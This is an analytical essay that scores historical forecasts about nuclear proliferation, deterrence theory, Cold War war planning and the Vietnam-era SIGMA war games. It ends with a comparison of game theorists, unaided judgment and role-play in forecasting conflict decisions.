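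Among the dangers the experts saw was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Their median forecast gave it a 25 percent chance of happening by 2030, and they thought it would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Participants who were less worried often cited the long success of deterrence, but this assumes that deterrence prevented nuclear war, which the record can't settle.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe before 2045 at 5 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 1 percent. Reaching 2045 without a catastrophe would therefore barely distinguish the two forecasts, whereas a catastrophe would favor the experts' forecast by five to one.

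## Why were forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons so wrong?

When Snow set his ten-year deadline, he assumed that many more countries would soon have the bomb. Most people who studied the question in 1960 thought so too. Their forecasts are easier to score than most nuclear predictions, because we can count the countries that got the bomb.

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveys six decades of these forecasts. In 1957 American intelligence judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each build nuclear weapons within a decade without outside help. In 1960 the National Planning Association, a private research group, rated countries on their technology and industry and concluded that 12 of them, including Belgium, Italy and Switzerland, could make a few plutonium bombs within five years.

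In February 1963 McNamara told President Kennedy that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes Kennedy telling reporters a month later that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He added that there could be 25 in the 1970s.

The British writer Leonard Beaton went further in 1966, suggesting that there could be 32 nuclear-armed states by 1995. In 1975, a year after India's first test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives. In 2003 its director, George Tenet, warned that the domino theory of the 21st century "may well be nuclear."

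| Year | Countries with nuclear weapons | Forecast for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2 (United States, Soviet Union) | |
| 1960 | 4 (Britain and France added) | |
| 1970 | 6 (China and Israel added) | Kennedy: 10 |
| 1975 | 7 (India added) | Kennedy: 15 or 20 |
| 1980 | 8 (South Africa added) | |
| 1990 | 9 (Pakistan added) | |
| 1995 | 8 (South Africa had disarmed) | Beaton: up to 32 |
| 2000 | 8 | |
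| 2010 | 9 (North Korea added) | |
| 2026 | 9 | |

The dates for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan are uncertain by a few years because all three built their first weapons in secret. The table leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and had returned them to Russia by 1996.

Yusuf finds that every country that got nuclear weapons had appeared on at least one forecaster's list, but that forecasters also named far too many others. Of the 24 countries Beaton named as future nuclear states, only Pakistan and South Africa built weapons. Independent experts were usually more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies.

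Forecasters also got the dates wrong, in both directions. In 1957 American analysts thought China would need major foreign help to get even one weapon within ten years. In 1960 they correctly expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964, but in 1962 they decided it might come several years after 1963. China tested a bomb in October 1964, using enriched uranium instead of the plutonium the analysts had expected.

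### Ability and desire

Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. He was wrong about Canada, which had chosen not to build a bomb even though Beaton and his colleague John Maddox calculated that it had been able to since 1957. Even if Healey had been right, he would have been generalizing from four countries.

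We now have many more cases. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) counts 39 countries that had engaged in nuclear activity that might have led to a bomb. Ten got one, and 28 gave up. Most of the 28 gave up after acquiring a research reactor, so getting closer to a bomb did not commit them to building one.

Pelopidas blames much of the error on the word "proliferation", which Wohlstetter applied to nuclear weapons in 1961. Biologists use it for cells that multiply by themselves, and Pelopidas thinks the metaphor led experts to forget that governments have to decide to build a bomb. The metaphor may have prolonged the error, but Healey and the National Planning Association made the same error before Wohlstetter used the word.

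Government analysts did think about motives. The stated task of a 1961 estimate, which the State Department published as the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), was to judge other countries' "capabilities and intentions". McNamara's 1963 memo also had a column for motivation, which Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces. These are the eight countries that the memo thought could test a bomb within six years:

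| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China |

Only China and Israel were rated above "moderate" for motivation, and both had the bomb by the end of the decade. India followed in 1974, after China had tested. Anyone who used both columns would have expected two or three new nuclear states, which is what happened. Kennedy's public warning left out the motives, and Yusuf thinks this made outside experts more alarmed.

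Several things limited countries' motivation to build nuclear weapons. The 1960 intelligence estimate judged that West Germany, Canada, Japan and Australia would rather have American protection than their own bombs, as long as they found that protection credible. Cost also discouraged them. McNamara expected bombs to become two to five times cheaper, but the physicist Christopher Hohenemser pointed out in 1962 that long-range missiles and bombers would still be prohibitively expensive. People in Sweden and Switzerland disagreed about whether their countries should have nuclear forces.

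Alliances explain only some of this restraint. Britain and France built bombs despite American protection, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up their weapons programs without a guarantee of it.

Forecasters also expected chain reactions, in which each new nuclear state would force its rivals to follow. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt sketched one that ran from India through Pakistan and the Middle East and might even reach Brazil and Argentina. Pelopidas offers Egypt as a counterexample. It gave up its nuclear ambitions in the early 1970s, when it knew more about Israel's program than before and had recently lost a war to Israel. But his claim that there is little evidence for chain reactions goes too far. India moved toward a bomb after China's test and Pakistan followed India, although the chain stopped at Pakistan.

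### Who did better?

In *The Politics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1973), the American political scientist George Quester looked at the countries that were reluctant to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those with them promise to work toward disarmament. Quester thought India might stay outside the treaty and Israel might build up an arsenal without testing, but that the treaty could still persuade the rest of the world to abstain. He thought so partly because attitudes had changed. Nuclear weapons were no longer the latest thing, he wrote, and "they lack respectability."

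In *Predicting Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon says simply that Quester was right. Quester was mostly right, though South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea were also exceptions. Krepon also praises Dunn, who was more cautious in 1982 than in 1977. Dunn predicted that sensible policies could keep the spread slow and limited, but that at least one country would probably break a binding promise within the decade. Iraq did, with a secret program that inspectors uncovered in 1991.

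Krepon chose these two books decades later, knowing how things had turned out, and there were so many forecasts to choose from that some forecasters were bound to look wise.

Some of the intelligence estimates were also fairly accurate. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the agencies in 1964 gave India a better than even chance of building a bomb, but wrongly thought Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided whether to build one. In 1966 they judged that only India was likely to start a weapons program in the next several years, and that Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the next most likely to want one. Pakistan and South Africa did build bombs, though South Africa needed less outside help than the agencies expected.

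### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

The best defence of Kennedy's forecast is that it prompted governments to prevent what it predicted. In Kennedy (1963), *The President's News Conference*, he was answering a question about a nuclear test ban he was still trying to negotiate, and he described what might happen if that effort failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later.

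Some declassified records support this defence. McNamara's memo compared the spread of nuclear weapons with and without a test ban, so its forecast was part of an argument for action from the start. The CIA thought the 1963 ban would discourage most countries politically and psychologically. In 1985 American intelligence reported that over the previous decade the costs of building a bomb had risen and the expected gains had fallen. Lavoy argues that President Johnson slowed the spread considerably by making the problem a priority.

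Other records suggest that much of the danger never existed. According to the 1985 report, the main reason for the improvement was that incentives in the developing world "have not been as strong as once thought." Four years before the treaty opened for signature, intelligence analysts judged that Japan and West Germany were unlikely to build bombs, for reasons that included public opinion and agreements with allies (National Security Archive, *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*).

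One sign that a forecast was self-defeating rather than false is that countries had started toward a bomb and turned back under pressure. South Korea and Taiwan did so in the 1970s, when Washington pressed them to stop their weapons work. Canada had turned the bomb down before Kennedy spoke, so his warning can't explain its decision. The forecaster should also have stated in advance what condition the forecast depended on, as Kennedy did, because otherwise almost any failed prediction could be excused as self-defeating.

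The bomb spread at about the same pace after Kennedy's warning as before it. Four countries had got it in the 18 years before the warning, or one every four and a half years. At that rate there would have been about seven nuclear powers by 1975, and there were seven. For his forecast of 15 or 20 to come true, the bomb would have had to spread four to six times as fast. Without the treaties it might have spread somewhat faster, but the motivation column gives little reason to expect so large an increase.

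Kennedy's forecast was therefore probably wrong even for a world without the treaties. The defence is stronger for later decades. Only three more countries have built bombs since 1975, probably in large part because of treaties, inspections and American pressure.

*Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) revives the same argument, warning that the barriers to proliferation are weakening, partly because American allies are losing confidence in Washington's protection. It does not forecast how many countries will build bombs, so nobody will be able to check it against the actual number.

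### A fairer test of the experts

Public warnings are a biased sample of what experts believe. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had earlier found experts mostly unimpressive at political forecasting, collected a better sample. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Fifteen of the forecasters specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread, and the rest were highly educated generalists.

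The forecasters considered 21 candidates, most of them countries, spending about a minute on each. They estimated the probability that each would officially declare itself a nuclear power, and back this up with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, when the last forecasts came due, India, Pakistan and North Korea had done so.

The researchers scored how well each group separated these three countries from the others. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went nuclear gave a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast about a country that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that at 25 years the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. Some of each group's average 25-year forecasts, also from that article,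 are below.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared and tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put the chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists.

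In 1997 the same study asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. Specialists on that subject did no better than anyone else, and the ranking scores fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that specialists had no advantage because borders change for too many different reasons. By contrast, a country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them.

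The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked fairly easy questions about a calm period. India had already exploded a device in 1974, and Pakistan could build a bomb by the late 1980s, so forecasters mainly had to predict whether the two countries would test weapons and declare them. Iran could also have built a bomb, but the specialists still came out ahead when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all done so.

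Experts did well here but badly in their public forecasts, partly because these forecasters had to give a probability for each country, whereas Beaton and the National Planning Association mostly listed countries that could build a bomb. The specialists' average probabilities add up to about 3.8 new declared nuclear states in 25 years, and the generalists' to about 4.0. The actual number was three. The generalists were nearly as close on the total, but they spread their probability over the wrong countries.

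The forecasters in the study were also anonymous and had no policy to promote. By 1988 they had seen 25 years in which many capable countries did not build the bomb, evidence that nobody had in 1963. The study therefore shows that specialists could pick out the likely countries once several programs were well known, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have done so in 1963.

### Two predictions from theory

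Another political scientist, Etel Solingen, suspects that the generalists were reasoning like realists. Realists in international relations start from the fact that no world government protects states from each other, and they conclude that a country with dangerous neighbors will eventually stop trusting its allies and want its own bomb. The generalists did give higher probabilities than the specialists to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, none of which has built a bomb.

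In 1981 Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more stable. He reasoned that even a small arsenal might survive an attack, so new nuclear states and their enemies would become more careful. He was right that the spread would be slow. His main claim is mostly untestable, because only Pakistan and North Korea have become nuclear states since he wrote, and we can't observe how they and their neighbors would have behaved without the bomb. India and Pakistan are the best available case, and their record is mixed. They have avoided all-out war since their 1998 nuclear tests, but they fought at Kargil in 1999.

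John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons it had inherited, because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. He also predicted that Ukraine would keep them whatever other countries said, but it gave them up, as it had promised to do in May 1992.

His warning about Russia was right. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. We can't test whether the weapons would have prevented this. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would first have had to turn the missiles into a usable deterrent while both Russia and the United States tried to stop it. Ukraine might eventually have deterred Russia, or Russia might have attacked sooner.

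## Did governments build forces and plan wars as the theory said they should?

Waltz's confidence in small arsenals came from a broader theory, usually called the nuclear revolution, about two rivals that can both retaliate after a first strike. Robert Jervis gave the fullest account of it in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. He argued that neither rival could win a nuclear war, so neither had much to gain from a crisis or from having more weapons than the other. Two reviewers in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* quote his main prediction that, if nuclear weapons had the influence they should, the superpowers would stay at peace, crises would be rare, and political outcomes would depend little on who had the stronger forces.

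Brendan Green, one of the theory's main critics, draws two more predictions from it in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of reviews of Green's 2020 book. They are that arms races would mostly waste money and that arms control would be easy because both sides would want to stop wasting it.

Jervis gets little credit for predicting peace, since by 1989 the superpowers had already gone four decades without a war. The prediction about arms racing is easier to judge, because McNamara had tried to act on a similar idea in the 1960s. In a 1963 record that Burr published, McNamara thought that being able to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry should prevent a deliberate attack. He recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force wanted 250 to 750 more, but he concluded that these would not significantly improve the outcome of a war.

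The United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines, much as the theory would suggest, but it kept adding warheads. Each superpower eventually had about 10,000 long-range warheads, although Charles Glaser, who defends the theory, thinks destroying between tens and a few hundred targets would be enough to bring down a society.

### The first American war plan

In 1960 a joint U.S. staff combined the nuclear plans of the Air Force and the Navy into a Single Integrated Operational Plan. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) reports that the plan had 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union and the rest in China, Eastern Europe and other Communist countries.

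The plan had little in common with Kahn's ladder, on which governments could pause and bargain. Its 16 options depended on how much warning the Americans got, from option 1, which launched the forces already on alert, to option 16, which allowed 28 hours to launch everything. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated in June 1961 that the full force would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. Even if the United States struck first, only about 42 percent of Soviet strategic forces would suffer severe damage.

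Much of the excess came from the planners' demand for near certainty. They wanted a 95 percent chance of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States. If each weapon had a 60 percent chance, three would give 94 percent and four 97 percent, so they would need four. Nobody was responsible for deciding how many weapons were enough, and the staff used all the ones the services supplied. According to the National Security Archive, the planners would have used three 80-kiloton weapons on a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki, which a single 20-kiloton bomb had devastated.

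The instructions for an emergency were just as crude. Until October 1968, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to respond with full nuclear strikes on both the Soviet Union and China. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries had launched it. President Johnson's advisers told him the instructions were dangerous, and he changed them.

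Civilians asked for more restrained war plans at least three times, as Burr's documents show.

| When | What civilians wanted | What the planners produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–62 | Attacks on Soviet forces that spared cities | Five options, the smallest of which used about 3,200 weapons by 1971 |
| 1974 | Limited strikes | A 1976 plan without any |
| 1980 | Smaller strikes, and a way to spare cities | Only large strikes, which would have destroyed the "spared" cities |

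Pentagon civilians discovered only years later what had happened to the 1980 instructions. The planners had defined "city" in a way that meant an order to spare one would not have protected it.

The planners had some reasonable objections to selective attacks. In the early 1960s they pointed out that nobody knew whether the Soviets would spare American cities in return, and that the communications needed for such an attack would probably not survive. The National Security Archive (2005) describes a later Pentagon study that similarly found American command centers were not fit to run a limited nuclear war.

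Their first briefing on the plan, in January 1969, startled Nixon and Kissinger. That May, after Nixon took part in an exercise aboard his airborne command post, his chief of staff wrote in his diary that the president was obviously worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths." Kissinger then spent years pressing the Pentagon for smaller options. But when he discussed some in 1974, he found many too timid. According to a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?*, he thought a nuclear strike had to have a decisive military effect to make the enemy stop. Schelling had told Kennedy nearly the opposite during the Berlin crisis.

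### The treaties of 1972

In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two small missile defense sites, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The theory seemed to have succeeded, since both governments had agreed to leave their cities open to attack and to stop adding launchers.

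Gavin finds in declassified records that Nixon did not accept the main ideas behind stability. He wanted nuclear superiority and saw political advantages in acting "recklessly" in a crisis. Kissinger told a meeting on nuclear weapons that, as he read history, politics, rather than the arms race itself, had caused every crisis.

Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal as part of détente, their effort to ease tensions with Moscow, and cared little about its details, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of Nitze's biography. In a conversation reprinted by Arms Control Wonk (2012), Nixon asked whether they wanted the agreement to cover submarine missiles. Kissinger said he didn't think so, but he didn't see how they could go against the Joint Chiefs.

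The agreements did not limit accuracy or the number of warheads on each missile. In March 1970 Garthoff, then on the American negotiating team, had urged a ban on missiles whose warheads could each hit a separate target. He warned that without a ban the United States would have more than 7,000 warheads on its missiles by 1976, and that the Soviets could catch up and aim some 3,300 warheads at protected American targets by the end of the decade. The White House gave the idea little attention. The Soviets did catch up, which led to the American fears of a window of vulnerability. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully in 1969 and 1970. The theory did not predict well what Washington would do, but Garthoff used much the same reasoning to predict the course of the arms race.

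After 1972 the United States spent heavily on weapons suited to counterforce, including the MX, Trident II and Pershing II missiles, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. Even officials who talked about stability took part. Schlesinger, a former RAND strategist, made strategic stability his "hobbyhorse" in the arms talks, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. But *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) quotes him telling a British minister that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made an agreement harder to verify.

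Green reviewed about 20,000 pages of documents and concluded that Washington had used arms control to compete. American leaders doubted they could match the Soviet Union in numbers of weapons, partly because Congress might not pay for it. They therefore tried to cap numbers while leaving themselves free to improve their technology, where they were ahead. On this evidence, the prediction that arms racing would slow and arms control would be easy was wrong.

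### Why did the race go on?

Some of the theory's defenders deny that it was a prediction. The political scientist Scott Sagan points out that Jervis, Waltz and Glaser were telling governments what to do, and freely admitted that governments weren't doing it. Green replies that such advice still implies a forecast, because if the advice is correct, sensible leaders should follow it, and something irrational must explain why they don't. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accuses Green of attacking a straw man.

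Jervis's own explanation was that leaders kept applying pre-nuclear ideas, such as the belief that destroying more of the enemy's forces always helps. He also saw that the mistake could sustain itself, since American officials who privately thought superiority useless might want it anyway because they believed Moscow took it seriously.

Some evidence supports him. In 1969 a Pentagon analyst advised that a major program to limit damage to the United States was not feasible, because the Soviets would probably build enough to cancel it out. Milne (2017) finds in *Hope Springs Eternal* that the technical basis for a very durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but both superpowers kept trying to escape it.

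Green thinks they had good reasons to try. New technology could make a safe force vulnerable, and a government could not be sure that its opponent believed in stalemate. In a crisis, a state that wrongly thinks it could win has more reason to stand firm than one that correctly sees a stalemate, so a state can gain by appearing to believe in victory. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews Green's argument along with a related one by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that a small arsenal discourages attack in peacetime but becomes a tempting target once a war has begun.

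The Soviet evidence supports Green more than the American evidence does. Austin Long, who has worked with him, cites a 1980s memorandum in which a Soviet adviser estimated that the land-based missile force could hit 80 targets in retaliation. The Soviets thought they needed to hit 200. American forces had also become much better at finding Soviet submarines than outside scholars knew.

But a country that can hit only 80 targets is far from disarmed. If a country has 10,000 warheads and 200 would destroy its enemy, the enemy has to eliminate more than 98 percent of them to be safe, assuming every surviving warhead gets through. Green himself thinks the United States came close to escaping the stalemate but never did. The balance was less secure than Jervis assumed, and Soviet leaders had reason to worry about it, but no American president could have counted on the country surviving a war.

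Gavin puts more weight on allies. Deterring an attack on the United States did not take much, but persuading West Germans that an American president would risk New York to defend them took far more. If they stopped believing this, they might want their own bomb. Washington therefore looked for some advantage over the Soviet Union, including the ability to strike first. Wohlstetter said in 1985 that the American strategic force was designed to deter or fight a war in Europe, not to deter an attack on the United States.

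China is a useful comparison because it did not promise to protect allies with its nuclear weapons. For decades it kept a small arsenal and seemed fairly relaxed about two much stronger rivals, as Gavin's explanation would lead us to expect. The Soviet Union fits less well. It had the larger army in Europe and did not need nuclear superiority to reassure its allies, but it built as many warheads as the United States. China has also been expanding its arsenal quickly, which Chinese promises to allies do not explain. In 2022 the Pentagon expected it to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

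Others blame the armed services and the companies that sold them weapons. The war plans are the best evidence for this view, since officers ignored presidential instructions for years. An admiral who had helped direct the planning staff recalled that the Strategic Air Command wanted overkill because it justified more forces and a larger budget. Green answers that the officers were defending plans for a single all-out attack, which is close to what the theory would recommend, and that civilians were the ones asking for ways to fight a nuclear war. He looked for signs that industry had influenced the White House or Congress and found few, though he grants that scholars using other sources might find more. The historian Jayita Sarkar thinks his theory underrates the influence of the companies that built the bombers and missiles. Several Soviet insiders thought arms makers had a large role in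 their country.

American leaders probably wanted accurate weapons mostly because of alliances and real doubts about survival. The military services' influence better explains why the war plans were so large and changed so slowly.

### Did anyone listen to the theorists?

Historian Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the strategists' ideas mostly served to justify what officials had already decided. Bomber basing fits this fairly well, since the Air Force had begun to bring its bombers home before Wohlstetter's team finished its study, and so does Nixon's arms control. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XV-1* summarizes Gavin's earlier finding that leaders relied on intuition and ideology far more than on academic reasoning about deterrence. Even Nixon and Kissinger, whom the roundtable calls the most theoretically inclined foreign policy team in American history, had their own view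 of deterrence.

Gavin nevertheless credits Schelling and his colleagues with helping shape several decisions, including keeping armed bombers in the air. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that rivals could cooperate to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. Members of the new Kennedy administration received copies within weeks of the inauguration. Ellsberg, by then working for the Pentagon, drafted one of McNamara's first attempts to change the guidance for the war plans. His draft had some effect, because the next plan at least separated attacks on Soviet forces from attacks on cities.

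Missile defense is probably the best evidence that the theorists influenced policy. Governments normally want to protect their people, so they needed an argument to see defenses as dangerous. In the 1960s McNamara adopted the argument that defenses would not work and would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Soviet officials at first found this bizarre, but in 1972 they signed a treaty based on it. They may have been persuaded, or may simply have wanted to stop an American system that would have been better than theirs.

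This matters for scoring because a theory that shapes policy helps create its own evidence. If theorists persuaded both governments not to defend their cities, the vulnerability of those cities in the 1970s was partly a policy, although supporters of the nuclear revolution say vulnerability is a fact and not a policy. In that case, their vulnerability can't also count as independent proof that defense was impossible. The period since 2002 provides better evidence. The United States left the ABM Treaty that year and has since been free to build whatever defenses it likes, but it still can't stop a large missile attack.

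The superpowers built counterforce weapons against the theorists' advice and still avoided war, so the peace isn't evidence that the advice was necessary. Sagan suggests testing whether those weapons made a mistaken first strike more likely. Soviet fears of an American attack suggest that some did. But he also gives a case where counterforce may have helped. American submarine hunting pushed many Soviet missile submarines back toward their own coasts, which would have given Washington more warning of an attack and less reason to fire in haste.

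### Was it politics that kept the peace in Europe?

Schelling and Halperin wrote that the likelihood of war depended largely on military technology and on what each side expected the other to do with it. Gavin argues in his 2026 essay that this gets the order wrong. In his account, Europe became more stable in 1963 because of a political settlement in which the United States would keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would stop demanding changes in West Berlin. The two governments reached this settlement piecemeal and left part of it unstated.

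The timing fits stability theory poorly. In 1963 the United States still had an overwhelming nuclear advantage, which theorists would have called unstable. By the 1970s the two sides were roughly equal and had signed treaties meant to keep them that way, yet détente collapsed. Gavin claims only that equality did not produce good relations, not that it caused the collapse.

A defender of the theory can answer that stability was supposed to keep rivals from attacking each other in a crisis, not to make them friendly, and that neither side attacked when relations soured after 1979. The American advantage in 1963 was also less useful than it looked. The Joint Chiefs had expected more than half of Soviet strategic forces to escape severe damage in 1961, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had just been badly frightened over Cuba. Fear of nuclear war may have made them willing to settle. Gavin's own view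 of Berlin is compatible with this. In his introduction to the reviews of Jervis, he suggests that without nuclear weapons there would probably have been no Berlin crisis, because Washington would never have promised to defend a city so deep in enemy territory.

Berlin's later history supports Gavin. Between 1963 and 1989 the nuclear balance shifted from American superiority to rough equality, but no Soviet leader issued another ultimatum over the city. The dispute over missiles in Europe in the late 1970s and early 1980s is harder for him to explain, because new weapons revived the fear of war although neither side had reopened the bargain over Berlin. That dispute doesn't vindicate stability theory either, because the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II were both mobile and hard to destroy on the ground, qualities that arms controllers had recommended.

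## Did other methods predict better than armchair theory?

The strategists' mistakes count against armchair theory only if some other method would have done better. One alternative was the war game, which officials in Washington used in 1964 to test the idea of bombing North Vietnam before the campaign began.

### The SIGMA games

In a political-military game, teams play governments and write down their moves, and a control team of experts decides what happens next. The Pentagon ran a series of these games on Southeast Asia, called SIGMA, between 1962 and 1967. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* covers a game held from April 6 to 9, 1964, with three teams of about 15 players each. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the southern insurgents, and the third played China.

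Most of the players were mid-ranking officers and civilian officials. The American team put growing pressure on North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency, but the team playing Hanoi sent more troops south. The Americans then had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would damage their prestige.

The Pentagon ran another game in September with more senior players, including Bundy, LeMay and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official who had worked at RAND, played the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh. This time the American team mined the port of Haiphong and destroyed every target on the game's original list. Hanoi kept fighting, since its farming economy could largely support itself and its allies supplied the rest. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's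 Defeat in Vietnam*, found that bombing repeatedly produced the same result in the series, even when the scenario, rules and players changed.

The games are now famous for their accuracy, but some of the best-known evidence for it is weak. In the September game, American marines went to Vietnam on February 26, 1965, ten days before they actually landed at Da Nang. But that date seems to have come from the opening scenario, which the staff wrote before play began, and the American team's first moves closely followed existing contingency plans. The diplomat William Sullivan recalled a game that ended in 1970 with 500,000 American troops stuck in Vietnam and draft riots at home. But the Pentagon cancelled the game he named, which was about Indonesia and Malaysia, so he was probably remembering a different one.

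The games' forecast of Hanoi's reply was more impressive. According to an American intelligence estimate from October 1964, gradually increasing air attacks would probably lead Hanoi to suspend its own attacks in the South for a while. The games had correctly indicated the opposite. But the State Department's intelligence bureau also got it right, in a dissent from the estimate. So did an interagency study led by State Department official Robert Johnson, which had concluded by March 1964 that bombing would not work.

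### Why did the warnings have so little effect?

President Johnson may never have heard the results, as Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they went further than McNamara. LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara objected that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his boss why the administration was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective, but he apparently got no answer.

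The officials also had no other plan they liked. Robert Johnson later wrote that they would not accept a negotiated settlement likely to end in a Communist takeover, and his committee could not suggest another way to prevent a takeover, according to Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*.

Speakers at the Hoover Institution's 2024 panel discussion *To War or Not to War* offered a more cynical explanation. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, later described the spring 1964 planning as an emotional "safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the election. The 1965 game began on July 26, two days before Johnson announced he was sending many more troops.

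The historian Mark Moyar objected at the same event that the games mostly tested gradual pressure, whereas the military chiefs wanted to hit hard at once. This is a fair criticism of the April game. In the September game, the American team eventually destroyed all its targets, but it escalated in stages, so the game could not test the effect of a sudden attack.

### How games mislead

Hanoi held out in the games partly because the control team decided it could. In September the control team also kept Chinese troops out of the fighting and refused to let the Americans use nuclear weapons, so the game was a poor test of whether the war would spread. Officials usually played a scenario only once, and a single game can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it would occur.

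The people who run a simulation can also bias its results. Most early games suggested that Soviet missiles would destroy American bombers on the ground, which was awkward for the Strategic Air Command. After the Command won control of the nuclear war plan in 1960, its computer simulations indicated new weaknesses in the Navy's carriers and missile submarines, which strengthened the case for buying more bombers. This example comes from The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013), a summary of an article by the historian Matthew Connelly and nine of his students.

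Connelly and his co-authors found that Cold War forecasts of all kinds were often badly wrong. In 1950, for example, the head of the Air Force predicted that the danger of a Soviet attack would peak in just eight months. But they argue that forecasting was useful because imagining a nuclear war taught officials not to fight one. In 1953 Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival long-term strategies, listened for a day, and largely ruled out preventive war. After a game about Berlin in the Kennedy years, the American players realized they would not be willing to go to war over the city, and one wrote that it was "very hard to get a war started."

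The Berlin game is good evidence that a game can teach players something about their own side. Connelly makes the larger claim that anticipating the future kept the Cold War from becoming open war. We can't test this, for the same reason we can't test whether deterrence did so. He and his students also concede that the habit of imagining attacks helped justify a huge arsenal on hair-trigger alert.

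### Game theorists against students

Schelling wrote in 1961 that one reason to organize games was that no straightforward analysis would predict the outcome. The New Zealand researcher Kesten Green tested this in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), building on experiments by the American forecasting specialist J. Scott Armstrong.

Green used six real disputes that few people would recognize. Participants read a description and picked the most likely decision from a short list. Some were game theorists, and others were mostly students using their unaided judgment. In the role-plays, each participant received a part, such as a union negotiator or a finance director, and the group then argued until it reached a decision or ran out of time. Its decision counted as the forecast. These are the percentages of correct forecasts:

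| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer's distribution proposal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| Football players' share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company and its customers | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
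| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

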